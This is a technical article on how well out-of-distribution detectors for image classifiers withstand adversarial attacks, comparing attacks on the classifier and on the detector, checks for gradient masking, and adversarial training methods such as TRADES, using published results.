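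It is debatable how much weight the two-sided figure deserves. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report it but consider the one-sided tests more reasonable in practice, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues call the two-sided scenario more speculative. An attacker who wants a car to brake at a mailbox gains nothing from altering stop signs as well. But the two-sided figure is a useful warning for a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect, because no threshold can separate scores that an attacker can put in the wrong order.

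### Attacking one output and measuring the other

In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested whether it matters which output an attack targets, using two defences trained on CIFAR-10. Open-Set Adversarial Defense (OSAD) combines adversarial training on ID images with layers that remove noise, and its developers had tested its detector by attacking the classifier. ATD, which Azizmalayeri's team developed, trains a separate network to tell ID from OOD features. The team attacked the classifier and the detector in turn and measured how both performed under each attack.

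| Defence | Measure | Attack on the classifier | Attack on the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSAD | Classification accuracy | 0.419 | 0.777 |
| OSAD | Detection AUROC | 0.813 | 0.544 |
| ATD | Classification accuracy | 0.622 | 0.847 |
| ATD | Detection AUROC | 0.918 | 0.837 |

Each attack does far more damage to its own target. OSAD's AUROC was 0.827 without any attack. The classifier attack lowered it by 0.014 and the detector attack lowered it by 0.283, so testing the detector with only the classifier attack would have shown about a twentieth of the damage. For ATD, whose AUROC was 0.943 without any attack, it would have shown about a quarter.

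The AUROCs under detector attack match those the paper reports for altered ID images alone, so the OOD images were evidently left unaltered. Altering only the ID images gives the fairest comparison available, because a classifier attack needs a true class and OOD images don't have one. It is also a mild test of the detectors. When both ID and OOD images were altered, OSAD's AUROC was 0.251 and ATD's was 0.693.

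Later results support the same conclusion. In 2025, Lyons Keenan and colleagues tuned four training methods until their accuracy under AutoAttack was nearly equal, between 47.1% and 48.0%. When the ID images were altered, the AUROC of the four detectors still ranged from 0.576 to 0.776.

### Small budgets and one-sided tests

A test that attacks the right output can also be too easy if its perturbation budget is small. Azizmalayeri and colleagues criticise earlier work for using a budget of 1/255 on CIFAR-10, since people can hardly see even a change of 8/255. The adversarially trained network with OpenMax had a two-sided AUROC of 0.821 with no attack, 0.633 at 4/255 and 0.415 at 8/255, so it was well above chance at the smaller budget but below chance at the larger one. The budget can also change how methods rank. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that HALO beat its rivals at every budget,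 except that ATOM was slightly better against OOD→ID attacks at 1/255.

A small perturbation budget can be enough to show that a detector is weak. Chen and colleagues found in 2020 that a budget of 1/255 broke several detectors, and a larger budget would only make them perform worse. But a detector that withstands 1/255 may still fail at a larger budget, so that result alone doesn't justify its developers calling it robust.

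ATOM also shows the danger of altering only the ID images or only the OOD images. It adds an extra class for outliers and trains on altered outliers, but never on altered ID images. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested it with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and handwritten digits as the OOD data. Its AUROC was 0.892 when they altered the digits and 0.049 when they altered the CIFAR-10 images. In tests by Stoica and colleagues, PRO had the same imbalance to a lesser degree.

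### Checks for hidden gradients

PGD needs enough steps to reach a harmful perturbation, and the easiest way to check this is to add steps and see whether the result changes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues ran this check on HALO, averaging the results over the OOD test sets and reducing the step size as the number of steps grew.

| Steps | AUROC, ID altered | AUROC, OOD altered | AUROC, both altered |
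|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.784 | 0.802 | 0.631 |
| 10 | 0.780 | 0.798 | 0.622 |
| 40 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |
| 120 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

Measured robustness changes little after 40 attack steps, the number used in the other experiments. Testing other defences may take more steps. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found ten steps enough for OSAD but needed 50 for ATD.

A flat line like this shows only that the attack has stopped improving, not that no better attack exists. In the example with the logits multiplied by 100, PGD would produce a flat line because it never moves. Croce and Hein note that with a fixed step size, ordinary PGD's loss levels off after a few iterations, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

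The choice of loss can avoid part of the problem. For an ID→OOD attack on a softmax-based score, Lyons Keenan and colleagues lower the same loss $\ell_{\text{ID}}$ as Chen and colleagues. The gradient of this loss with respect to each logit is $p_c - 1/K$. At logits of (400, 100, 0), the gradient is about (0.67, −0.33, −0.33), which gives the attack a clear direction where the usual classification loss gives none.

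Transferred attacks test whether a defended network has hidden gradients. The attacker computes perturbations on a different network, whose gradients are usable, and applies them to the defended one. If they do more damage than perturbations computed from the defended network's own gradients, those gradients were misleading. Lyons Keenan and colleagues exchanged altered images between HALO and ATD. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and both in-distribution and OOD images altered, HALO's AUROC was 0.455 under perturbations computed on HALO and 0.692 under those computed on ATD, so HALO passed the check. Azizmalayeri and colleagues had already tested ATD with perturbations from seven other models. With both kinds of image altered, its AUROC never fell below 0.865, compared with 0.693 under direct attack.

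Square Attack makes the check without using gradients. Lyons Keenan and colleagues adapted it to keep a random change only if it moved the entropy of the output in the direction the attacker wanted. After 1,000 iterations, HALO's two-sided AUROC was 0.686, again well above the 0.455 under PGD. This is reassuring, though the query limit for Square Attack in AutoAttack is five times as high.

Both checks can expose a defence that hides its gradients, but passing them is only modest evidence of robustness, since a transferred or random attack may be weak. A more demanding test is an attack designed for the particular defence. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) gives an example from a related problem, detecting unusual images after seeing only a few normal ones. The defence shifts each image at random, which makes any single gradient unreliable.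 The tailored attack averages the gradient over ten random shifts at every step and works through every component of the system. On the MVTec-AD dataset, the AUROC was 97.7% without an attack, 76.2% under 20 steps of ordinary PGD and 67.1% under the tailored attack. On the VisA dataset, the tailored attack was slightly weaker than PGD, leaving an AUROC of 62.5% compared with 61.8%, so it is better to report the lower of the two results.

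None of these checks shows whether the attack targets the right output. An attack on the classifier can use many steps and have good gradients, yet barely change the detection score.

### What recent papers attack

Li and colleagues report some of the best figures in the field for their method, Sharpness-aware Geometric Defense (SaGD), with an average AUROC of 94.8% on CIFAR-10 over unaltered images and five attacks. The attacks are PGD, the fast gradient sign method, FAB, Jitter and the Carlini-Wagner attack, all from a standard toolbox, with ten steps and a budget of 8/255 on both ID and OOD images. All five are attacks on a classifier. For example, the loss the paper gives for Jitter measures how far the softmax output is from the true label.

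SaGD's detector uses the distance from an image's features to those of one of its nearest neighbours among the training images, rather than the softmax output. The paper describes no attack that raises or lowers this distance. It also reports tests with Auto-PGD and AutoAttack, which it calls adaptive, but the term refers to how the attack sets its steps, not to the detector.

The results suggest that the attacks do not target the detection score. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, SaGD's AUROC is 87.3% on unaltered images and 88.1% under PGD, and four of the five attacks raise it slightly. An attack on the score should not raise AUROC, because the attacker could always leave the images unaltered. ATD's results also suggest this, since its AUROC is 79.6% under ten steps of PGD but 83.9% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack is the stronger attack on a classifier.

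Three of these papers report results for two older defences, ATOM and ATD, which can be compared to show how the choice of target affects the figures. All three use CIFAR-10 as the ID data and attack both ID and OOD inputs using PGD at 8/255. The values are AUROCs averaged over the OOD test sets.

| Paper | Target of the attack | ATOM, no attack | ATOM, attacked | ATD, no attack | ATD, attacked |
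|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | Detector | 0.983 | 0.067 | 0.943 | 0.693 |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | Detector | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.880 | 0.489 |
| Li and colleagues | Classifier | 0.882 | 0.726 | 0.942 | 0.796 |

The papers also use different OOD images and numbers of steps, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained ATD without the extra data that its developers had used. That may explain much of the spread for ATD, but it can hardly explain why ATOM's figure goes from close to 0 to 0.726. SaGD's figures are useful for judging whether a detector stays steady when someone attacks the classifier, but they are not evidence that the detector would withstand an attack on itself.

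*TriScore* (October 2026) also uses classifier attacks for its main results, ten in total. It labels the protocol non-adaptive and states that the attacks don't target the detector, so a careful reader can at least tell what the results measure.

Stoica and colleagues' evaluation is harder to judge. They attack a detection score, both to raise it and to lower it, but they define the attacks in terms of an underlying score such as the MSP or energy. Their detector, ROSS, computes that score for many noisy copies of an image and combines the median with a measure of how much the scores vary. They also argue that ROSS resists gradient-based attacks because it computes no gradients itself. This doesn't follow, because an attacker can average gradients over noisy copies, much as the attack on the anomaly detector averages over random shifts. If their attacks target only the underlying score, the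 figures for ROSS are probably too high.

*RODEO* (2025), a method for training outlier detectors, is tested more thoroughly. The evaluation attacks the final outlier score with 1,000 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. It also uses AutoAttack and a newer variant of it that adapts to the model and the test data.

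## Why does adversarial training of the classifier leave the detector exposed?

Adversarial training adjusts a network's weights according to its output on labelled ID images and altered versions of them. This gives a detector built on the same network some protection when an attacker alters an ID image, such as a stop sign, though how much depends on the detection score. It doesn't guarantee any protection when the attacker alters an OOD image, such as a mailbox. Adversarial training also tends to make the network less accurate and less confident, which brings the scores of stop signs and mailboxes closer together even without an attack.

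### What a low loss around a stop sign guarantees

Suppose the worst-case classification loss around one image $x$ with true class $y$ is at most $c$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \left[-\log p_y(x+\delta)\right] \le c$$

Then the true class keeps a probability of at least $e^{-c}$ under every permitted perturbation. The MSP, as the largest class probability, can't be lower than that:

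$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x+\delta) \;\ge\; p_y(x+\delta) \;\ge\; e^{-c}$$

If $e^{-c}$ is at least the threshold $\tau$, no ID→OOD attack on the MSP can succeed at this image. The bound also limits the entropy of the output, which is highest when the other classes share the remaining probability equally. The table assumes ten classes, for which a uniform output has an entropy of 2.30.

| Worst-case loss $c$ | Lowest possible MSP | Highest possible entropy | Correct class guaranteed? |
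|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.52 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.53 | yes |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 2.15 | no |

At a loss of 0.1, the classifier still labels the stop sign correctly, and the image passes a detector with a threshold of 0.8. At a loss of 1.2, the output may be 0.30 for "stop" and about 0.08 for each of the other nine signs, which has an entropy close to that of an even output. The classifier is still right, but the detector rejects the image. The same loss could come from an output of 0.30 for "stop" and 0.70 for "yield", which is a classification error. Only a loss below $\log 2$, about 0.69, rules out a wrong class, because the true class then has more than half of the probability.

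Many images don't get a useful bound. The 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues misclassified 54% of CIFAR-10 test images under attack. A misclassified image's true class has a probability of at most one half, so the worst-case loss on each of those images was at least 0.69. The training objective is an average over images, which can be low even when some losses are very high. An average worst-case loss of 1.2 guarantees that the true class's lowest probability, averaged over the images, is at least 0.30, but it guarantees nothing about any particular stop sign. And because PGD may miss the worst perturbation, the real $c$ can be higher than the one measured in training.

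Even a loss near zero doesn't bound the energy score, because lowering all the logits by the same amount changes the score but not the loss. The Mahalanobis score can also change while the logits, and therefore the loss, stay the same. Whether an attacker can find perturbations that change these scores without changing the loss depends on the network, but the training objective doesn't penalize them.

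### No term for the mailbox

Two networks can give identical outputs on every training sign and every permitted alteration of those signs, yet differ on a photograph of a mailbox. The first might spread its probability evenly over the sign classes, while the second outputs "stop" with a probability of 0.99. The adversarial training objective has the same value for both networks, so minimising it does not favour the first.

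The objective also puts no limit on how fast the score can change near the mailbox photograph. Suppose the network gives the unaltered photograph an MSP of 0.39. A change of 8/255 may raise the MSP to 0.95 without affecting the training loss, because neither version of the photograph is in the training set or within the perturbation budget of a training image. Adding outlier exposure would lower the starting score but wouldn't limit how far an attacker can raise it.

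Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that adversarial training alone can't make a detector robust because it includes no OOD images and reduces accuracy. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), which is about finding classifiers with hidden backdoors, also attributes the weakness of adversarially trained classifiers as detectors to the lack of OOD images in training.

Even without a bound, adversarial training may give the detector some protection. A network uses the same layers for every image, and a mailbox has edges, colours and lettering much like those on a sign. If training makes the network's response to those features steadier on signs, the response will probably be somewhat steadier on mailboxes too. This argument relies on how networks tend to generalise, and only measurements can show how far it holds.

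### Keeping the whole output stable

TRADES, an alternative to standard adversarial training from 2019, separates accuracy from stability. Lyons Keenan and colleagues, whose method HALO builds on it, give the objective as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\left[-\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D(x,\delta)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the unaltered image. The second compares the network's outputs before and after the attack, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

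$$D(x,\delta) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c(x)\,\log\frac{p_c(x)}{p_c(x+\delta)}$$

$D$ is zero if the two outputs are identical and grows as they move apart. A larger weight $\beta$ favours stability over accuracy on unaltered images.

This term penalises both changes an attacker might make to the stop sign with logits (4, 1, 0). Reordering the logits to (1, 4, 0) gives a divergence of 2.67, and flattening them to (1.2, 1.0, 0.9) gives 0.68. Standard adversarial training also penalises both changes, through the probability of the true class. TRADES instead keeps the output close to its value on the unaltered image, even if that output was wrong.

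A small divergence limits how far the MSP can move in either direction. If $D(x,\delta)$ is at most $k$ for every permitted perturbation, then Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

$$\left|S_{\text{MSP}}(x+\delta) - S_{\text{MSP}}(x)\right| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left|p_c(x+\delta)-p_c(x)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{k}{2}}$$

The first step holds because probabilities add up to 1, so whatever one class loses the others gain. With $k = 0.02$, the MSP can change by at most 0.1, so a stop sign that starts at 0.936 stays above a threshold of 0.8. With $k = 0.5$, the MSP can change by up to 0.5, and from $k = 2$ the bound no longer limits the change. In the flattening example, the bound is 0.58 and the MSP falls by 0.55, so the bound can be fairly tight.

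If the same bound held around a mailbox, a mailbox with an MSP of 0.39 could reach at most 0.49 when $k = 0.02$, and the detector would still reject it. But TRADES keeps $D$ small only around ID training images, so $k$ can have any value around a mailbox. The energy score has no bound either, because $D$ depends only on the softmax output.

The theory behind TRADES has the same limit. It divides the errors under attack into errors on unaltered images and errors on correctly classified images that lie within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary between classes. Reducing the second group means moving class boundaries away from ID images. The detector has a separate boundary, the set of inputs where $S(x) = \tau$, and an OOD→ID attacker has to push the mailbox image across it. However, the loss term that reduces the second group doesn't require labels, so it could also be computed for unfamiliar images,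 as HALO does with its training outliers.

### Scores that start closer together

Even on the ID side, where the objective does limit the attacker, adversarial training can leave the detector with less room for error. Consider an ID image $x$ and an OOD image $x'$. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the most that an attacker can lower the first score and $\Delta(x')$ the most that an attacker can raise the second. The ID image still scores higher after a two-sided attack only if

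$$S(x) - S(x') \;>\; \Delta(x) + \Delta(x')$$

Adversarial training reduces $\Delta(x)$ directly and may reduce $\Delta(x')$ through generalisation, but it often shrinks the left-hand side too. For example, a stop sign might score 0.95 and a mailbox 0.50 on an ordinary network, but 0.70 and 0.45 after adversarial training. If an attacker can move each score by 0.15 on the new network, a two-sided attack reverses their order, because the gap of 0.25 is smaller than the combined shift of 0.30. The same attack would fail against the original gap of 0.45.

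The fall in confidence follows from the loss. Suppose the network can't tell certain altered images apart, and 60% of them are stop signs and 40% are yield signs. Giving "stop" a probability of 0.99 on all of them produces an average loss of 1.85, because the loss on the yield signs is so high. The average is lowest, at 0.67, when the probability is 0.60. Training therefore pushes the network towards less confident predictions on altered images. It also makes the output change less within the budget around each unaltered image, so predictions on the unaltered images tend to become less confident as well.

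Lower confidence harms the detector when the scores of ID images fall towards those of OOD images and the distance an attacker can move the scores doesn't shrink in proportion. Halving every score and the threshold would do no harm, because the detector would accept and reject the same images and an attacker would move every score only half as far. Azizmalayeri and colleagues plotted OSAD's detection scores and found that those of both ID and OOD images shifted markedly under attacks of 8/255.

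### Does a better classifier make a better detector?

Azizmalayeri's and Lyons Keenan's teams both argue that the loss of accuracy itself hurts detection. They rely on *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021), which studied the closely related task of recognising when an image belongs to a class that was absent from training. On small benchmarks, typically made by training on some classes of a dataset and holding back the rest, accuracy on the known classes and AUROC had a correlation of 0.95. Differences between the datasets presumably explain part of this correlation, since classifying images and detecting unseen classes are both easier with handwritten digits than with small photographs of 200 kinds of object.

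They then tested many kinds of network on ImageNet, with 1,000 unseen classes that were similar to the training classes and 1,000 that were not. The correlation was 0.88 for the similar classes and 0.63 for the dissimilar ones. Within one family, the ResNets, it was at least 0.99 for both.

Vaze and colleagues also raised accuracy deliberately, through longer training, more varied distortions of the training images and softened labels. On TinyImageNet, the MSP's AUROC rose from 0.577 to 0.827. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although each change might affect the scores other than through accuracy.

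Their explanation relies on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, among the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.7, it is right on 70%. With unlimited data, the network that minimises the usual classification loss is calibrated, so a network that generalises better should be better calibrated, and its low confidence should be a better sign that something is wrong. The argument is weak for unfamiliar images, because calibration describes how often the network is right on images from the training distribution. A perfectly calibrated traffic-sign classifier could still give a mailbox a confidence of 0.99.

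Later work found that the link between accuracy and detection weakens among accurate models. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) reports rank correlations between the two of 0.60 to 0.73 at most levels of difficulty, but only 0.34 to 0.43 among the most accurate fifth of the models. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in training method, using 21 detectors and eight sets of OOD images.

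Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose, and the correlation over all 56 networks was 0.04. The most accurate network, at 80.9%, had an average AUROC of only 0.74. Its training recipe included heavy regularisation, which can compress the features and make those of ID and OOD images overlap.

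Most of the networks in the lower range, where the link does hold, are adversarially trained. Krumpl and colleagues tested the networks on unaltered images and reported the following averages over all the detectors and OOD sets.

| Budget in training | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 0.89 | 42% |
| 0.5/255 | 73.8% | 0.87 | 48% |
| 1/255 | 72.1% | 0.86 | 53% |
| 2/255 | 69.1% | 0.83 | 59% |
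| 4/255 | 63.9% | 0.80 | 65% |
| 8/255 | 54.6% | 0.71 | 73% |

At 8/255, nearly three quarters of unfamiliar images get past the detector even without an attack. Krumpl and colleagues note that adversarial training also compresses the margins between logits, which is consistent with the argument about cautious answers. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) found a similar pattern in eight adversarially trained ResNet-50s, where weak training barely affected detection and strong training made it much worse.

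Accuracy matters partly because many detectors confuse difficult ID images with unfamiliar ones. Krumpl and colleagues found that the MSP, averaged over the 56 networks, had an AUROC of 0.907 when they compared OOD images with correctly classified ID images, but 0.677 when they used misclassified ones. If those two figures stayed fixed, a drop in accuracy from 75.9% to 54.6% would lower the overall AUROC of the MSP from 0.85 to 0.80, because more images would be misclassified. The average AUROC in the table falls by much more, so the scores probably also become less informative for images that the network still classifies correctly.

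The effect depends on the detector. GRAM, which compares statistics from several layers with those of the training images, had an AUROC of 0.897 for both correctly classified and misclassified images. Lower accuracy therefore does not necessarily hurt such a detector the way it hurts the MSP. None of these studies attacked the detector, so they support the claim that scores start closer together but can't be used to estimate what happens once an attacker moves them.

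### Four networks in two dimensions

To test whether protecting the classifier protects the detector, Lyons Keenan and colleagues built an example small enough to plot. Each input is a point on a plane, with both coordinates between −10 and 10. All the data lie in four squares, each three units wide:

| Data | Horizontal range | Vertical range |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | 0 to 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Class 1 | −3 to 0 | −4.5 to −1.5 |
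| Outliers, upper left | −7 to −4 | 4 to 7 |
| Outliers, lower right | 4 to 7 | −7 to −4 |

The training data were 1,000 random points from each class and 1,000 from the two outlier squares together. An attacker may move each coordinate of a point by up to 1.5, so altered points can reach a border of that width around each square. No outlier can reach the border of a class, and the borders of the two classes touch but do not overlap. According to Lyons Keenan and colleagues, a model could therefore handle every permitted attack correctly. This is nearly true, except along the horizontal axis, where the two classes' borders touch. A continuous classifier has to give both classes equal probability there, so an MSP detector with a threshold of 0.9 will reject a thin strip on either side.

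The experiment used four copies of a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, each trained for 400 passes through the data. All four learned to classify the ID points and to give low-confidence predictions on the unaltered outliers. The copies differed only in where the TRADES stability term applied.

| Stability term in training | Class of altered ID points | Detection of altered outliers |
|---|---|---|
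| None | some errors | some accepted |
| ID points only | correct | some accepted |
| Outliers only | some errors | rejected |
| Both | correct | rejected |

The network in the second row assigned the right class throughout the borders of both ID squares, but the detector accepted parts of the borders around the outliers. This happened even though the network had seen unaltered outliers during training, an advantage that an ordinary adversarially trained classifier doesn't have.

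The coordinates suggest how this can happen. A horizontal line at a height of 4.25 crosses both the upper-left outlier square, which ends at −4, and the class 0 square, which starts at 0. With the stability term on ID points only, training requires a confident output as far left as −1.5 and an unsure output up to −4, leaving the 2.5 units in between unconstrained. If the detector's boundary settles halfway, at −2.75, an attacker can move an outlier from −4 to −2.5 and get it accepted. Adding the term on outliers extends the unsure region to −2.5, so the boundary has to fall between −2.5 and −1.5, where neither attack can cross it.

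With no stability term, a boundary halfway between the squares would be at −2, where neither attack could cross it on this line. The real network did worse because its boundaries weren't so evenly spaced. But the calculation shows that training on altered ID points alone can push the detector's boundary towards the outliers and make an OOD→ID attack easier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues saw a related effect in an earlier two-dimensional example with a detector but no classifier. When they altered only the ID points during training, the accepted region around those points widened. It tightened when they altered only the OOD points, which helped slightly against OOD→ID attacks but could make ID→OOD attacks easier.

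The second network failed because of what its training objective left out. The fourth network handled both attacks, so the task was possible for a network of that size. The second network is a counterexample, and one is enough to show that robustness of the classifier doesn't imply robustness of the detector.

The test with squares can't show how large the problem is for photographs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose the squares' positions and an attack budget equal to half their width, and a different layout could have made the gap smaller or larger. The test outliers also came from the same two squares as the training outliers, whereas a real detector receives images of objects that nobody thought to include in training. The distance between images matters less for photographs. Photographs of a mailbox and a stop sign usually differ by far more than 8/255 in many pixels, so an attack succeeds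 because the network's output changes steeply over short distances, not because the two images are close together.

Training on ID images can also reduce that steepness elsewhere, and the two kinds of robustness are less separate on real images than on the plane. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with TRADES and no outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, its AUROC under OOD→ID attacks was 0.586, compared with 0.002 for outlier exposure.

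## How much of the classifier's protection carries over in experiments?

Adversarial training of a classifier also makes its out-of-distribution (OOD) detector harder to fool. Researchers have tested this by training networks against classifier attacks and then giving them OOD images, with and without perturbations. On small photographs, though, the detector still performs near or below chance in most tests at 8/255, and it accepts more OOD images even without an attack.

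### Steering an unfamiliar image towards a chosen class

In 2019, Sehwag and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that had been trained with PGD at 8/255 and classified 87.2% of unaltered test images correctly. For each starting image, they used PGD at the same budget to try to make the network predict a random class other than its current prediction. Because every image had a target class, success rates for ID and OOD images are directly comparable. They repeated the test with a harder target, the class the network rated least likely.

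| Starting images | Mean top probability before the attack | Success, random target | Success, least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | 0.93 | 22.9% | 5.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.74 | 44.9% | 4.9% |
| VOC12 photographs | 0.75 | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Photographs from the internet | 0.74 | 46.3% | 12.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.52 | 87.9% | 7.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 0.81 | 5.1% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline figure, a success rate up to four times higher for OOD images than for ID images, comes from the noise images. For OOD photographs, the rate is 2.0 to 2.4 times the ID rate, and for digits it is lower than the ID rate. On an ordinary network, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on both ID and OOD images. Adversarial training therefore stopped about 77% of attacks on ID images and 45% to 55% of attacks on OOD photographs, so roughly 60% to 70% of the protection carried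 over to those photographs.

Part of the remaining gap probably arises because the network is less confident on unfamiliar photographs than on familiar ones before the attack, so a smaller change in scores is enough for another class to overtake the top one. When the attack targeted the least likely class, ImageNet photographs were no easier to steer than ID images.

The results were far worse for a network trained on handwritten digits. With a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range, the attack succeeded on 1.5% of digits but on at least 95% of images from every other source. One plausible reason is that nearly all pixels in the digit images are either black or white. A network can resist changes to these images by ignoring small deviations from black or white, but this doesn't help with a photograph full of greys.

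Sehwag and colleagues ran these tests without a detector, so a success means only that the classifier assigned the image to the attacker's chosen class. When the attack succeeded on a photograph, the classifier's top probability averaged 0.78 to 0.80, not much above its value before the attack, so an MSP detector might have caught some of these images.

### When leaving the image alone works better

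A year later, much of the same team tested detectors as well. In *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020) trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and one adversarially at 8/255, then measured the share of OOD images that each detector accepted at the 95% threshold. Four of their detectors use the classifier's network: ODIN, the Mahalanobis score, outlier exposure and Network Agnostophobia, a close relative of outlier exposure. The table gives their results for ImageNet photographs. The last column counts only the altered images that the network also assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

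| Detector | Ordinary network, unaltered | Ordinary network, attacked | Adversarially trained, unaltered | Adversarially trained, attacked | Accepted in the chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7% | 100.0% | 72.8% | 49.2% | 20.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% | 88.7% | 46.0% | 47.9% | 41.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 31.1% | 100.0% | 68.6% | 65.6% | 32.5% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2% | 97.1% | 58.6% | 57.3% | 39.7% |

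After adversarial training, ODIN accepted 72.8% of the unmodified photographs, so an attacker who only wants a photograph accepted can succeed at least that often without changing anything. The reported fall in attack success, from 100% to 49.2%, therefore overstates the protection. Attack success was also lower than the acceptance rate for unmodified images in 14 of the 24 combinations of these four detectors with six sets of OOD images, including all six sets for ODIN and for outlier exposure.

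The attack used here was therefore not the strongest one against the detector. It also tried to make the classifier predict a chosen class, and on a network that resists this, the attempt evidently made some images look less like in-distribution data. For the adversarially trained network, the columns showing results under attack give only lower bounds on what a pure OOD→ID attack could achieve, and these bounds are loose for ODIN.

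The last column is a fairer measure of what the training achieved. An attacker who needs a mailbox to pass as one particular sign succeeded every time against ODIN on the ordinary network and one time in five on the adversarially trained one. If any sign will do, the improvement is at most from 100% to 72.8%. The Mahalanobis detector isn't affected by this problem, since attacks on it never lowered the acceptance rate. Its results varied a good deal between image sets. Adversarial training cut the acceptance rate under attack from 88.7% to 47.9% on ImageNet but only from 95.4% to 86.8% on VOC12.

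### The price on unaltered images

These figures show that adversarial training clearly hurts detection in a system that nobody attacks. The Mahalanobis detector accepted almost half of the ImageNet photographs, up from one in fourteen. To see why, Song and colleagues projected the features of the last convolutional layer onto a plane. Features of CIFAR-10 images were clearly separate from those of other images on the ordinary network but overlapped heavily with them on the adversarially trained one. Such a projection can distort distances, but the overlap is consistent with the detection rates.

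The figures for noise images are less dependable because they also vary with the architecture. A detector trained with outlier exposure accepted no Gaussian noise on the ordinary network and 93.7% of it after adversarial training. On a second architecture, it accepted 99.5% even without adversarial training.

Training with a smaller budget does less harm to the detection of unaltered OOD images. When Chen and colleagues trained against changes of 1/255, the share of these images that passed an MSP detector rose from 51.7% to 67.0% on CIFAR-10, from 81.7% to 85.5% on CIFAR-100, and from 1.1% to 1.5% on traffic signs. This fits the 2026 ImageNet results of Krumpl and colleagues, where the average rate rose steadily with the training budget.

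That average hides large differences between detectors. Among networks less accurate than an ordinary one, most of which are adversarially trained, detection by MSP and GEN worsens steeply as accuracy falls. It worsens only modestly for KNN, which measures the distance to nearby training images in feature space, and for fDBD, which also relies on distances. Krumpl and colleagues found that the kind of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC across all 56 networks. The pairing of training method and detector explained 21%, far more than either did alone.

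How much adversarial training harms detection therefore depends on the score, and someone who has to use an adversarially trained network can recover part of the loss by choosing another one. For networks with unusual training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores that use distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and the relative Mahalanobis score, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class. They didn't test whether their recommendation holds under attack, and the CIFAR-10 results below give some reason to doubt that it does.

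### One step of brightness

Chen and colleagues also attacked the detector, altering both ID and OOD images. They trained their ADV network with ordinary adversarial training and no outliers, and used the MSP as its detection score. The table compares this network with an undefended one at an attack budget of 1/255. It shows accuracy under an attack on the classifier and AUROC under the two-sided attack on the detector.

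| ID data | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, ADV | AUROC, undefended | AUROC, ADV | FPR95, ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 88.5% | 97.1% | 0.733 | 0.948 | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25.4% | 84.8% | 0.103 | 0.667 | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.3% | 54.6% | 0.024 | 0.413 | 99.6% |

On traffic signs, nearly all of the classifier's protection carries over to the detector. On CIFAR-10, the classifier recovers most of the accuracy it lost to the attack, and the detector's AUROC rises from 0.103 to 0.667. That is a large gain for a method that never trains on unfamiliar images, but with an FPR95 of 98.4%, the detector would be of little use in a car. On CIFAR-100, the detector stays below chance even though the classifier withstands the attack on more than half of the images.

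The gains shrink quickly as the attack budget grows. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of ADV was 0.560 at 2/255, 0.499 at 3/255 and 0.480 at 4/255. On traffic signs it was still 0.812 at 4/255, compared with 0.064 for the undefended network. But the FPR95 on traffic signs had risen from 18.0% to 92.2% at 2/255, even though the AUROC there was 0.899. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between neighbouring budgets mean little.

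### Larger budgets, one side at a time

The two-sided test can't show which attack does the damage. Azizmalayeri and colleagues separated the two sides in 2022, using classifiers trained at 8/255 with either ordinary adversarial training (AT) or helper-based adversarial training (HAT). HAT starts from TRADES and tries to avoid moving class boundaries further from the training images than the budget requires. It takes the perturbation $\delta$ that an attack finds for a training image $x$, doubles it, and trains the network to give $x + 2\delta$ the label that an ordinary network gives to $x + \delta$. This trains the network to keep its prediction the same within the budget but lets the prediction change beyond it.

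The table gives AUROCs averaged over eight OOD sets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. OpenMax, the third score, recalibrates the logits with a statistical model of each class.

| Training and score | No attack | 4/255, ID | 4/255, OOD | 4/255, both | 8/255, ID | 8/255, OOD | 8/255, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT, MSP | 0.735 | 0.573 | 0.564 | 0.394 | 0.462 | 0.442 | 0.174 |
| AT, relative Mahalanobis | 0.836 | 0.640 | 0.690 | 0.453 | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.151 |
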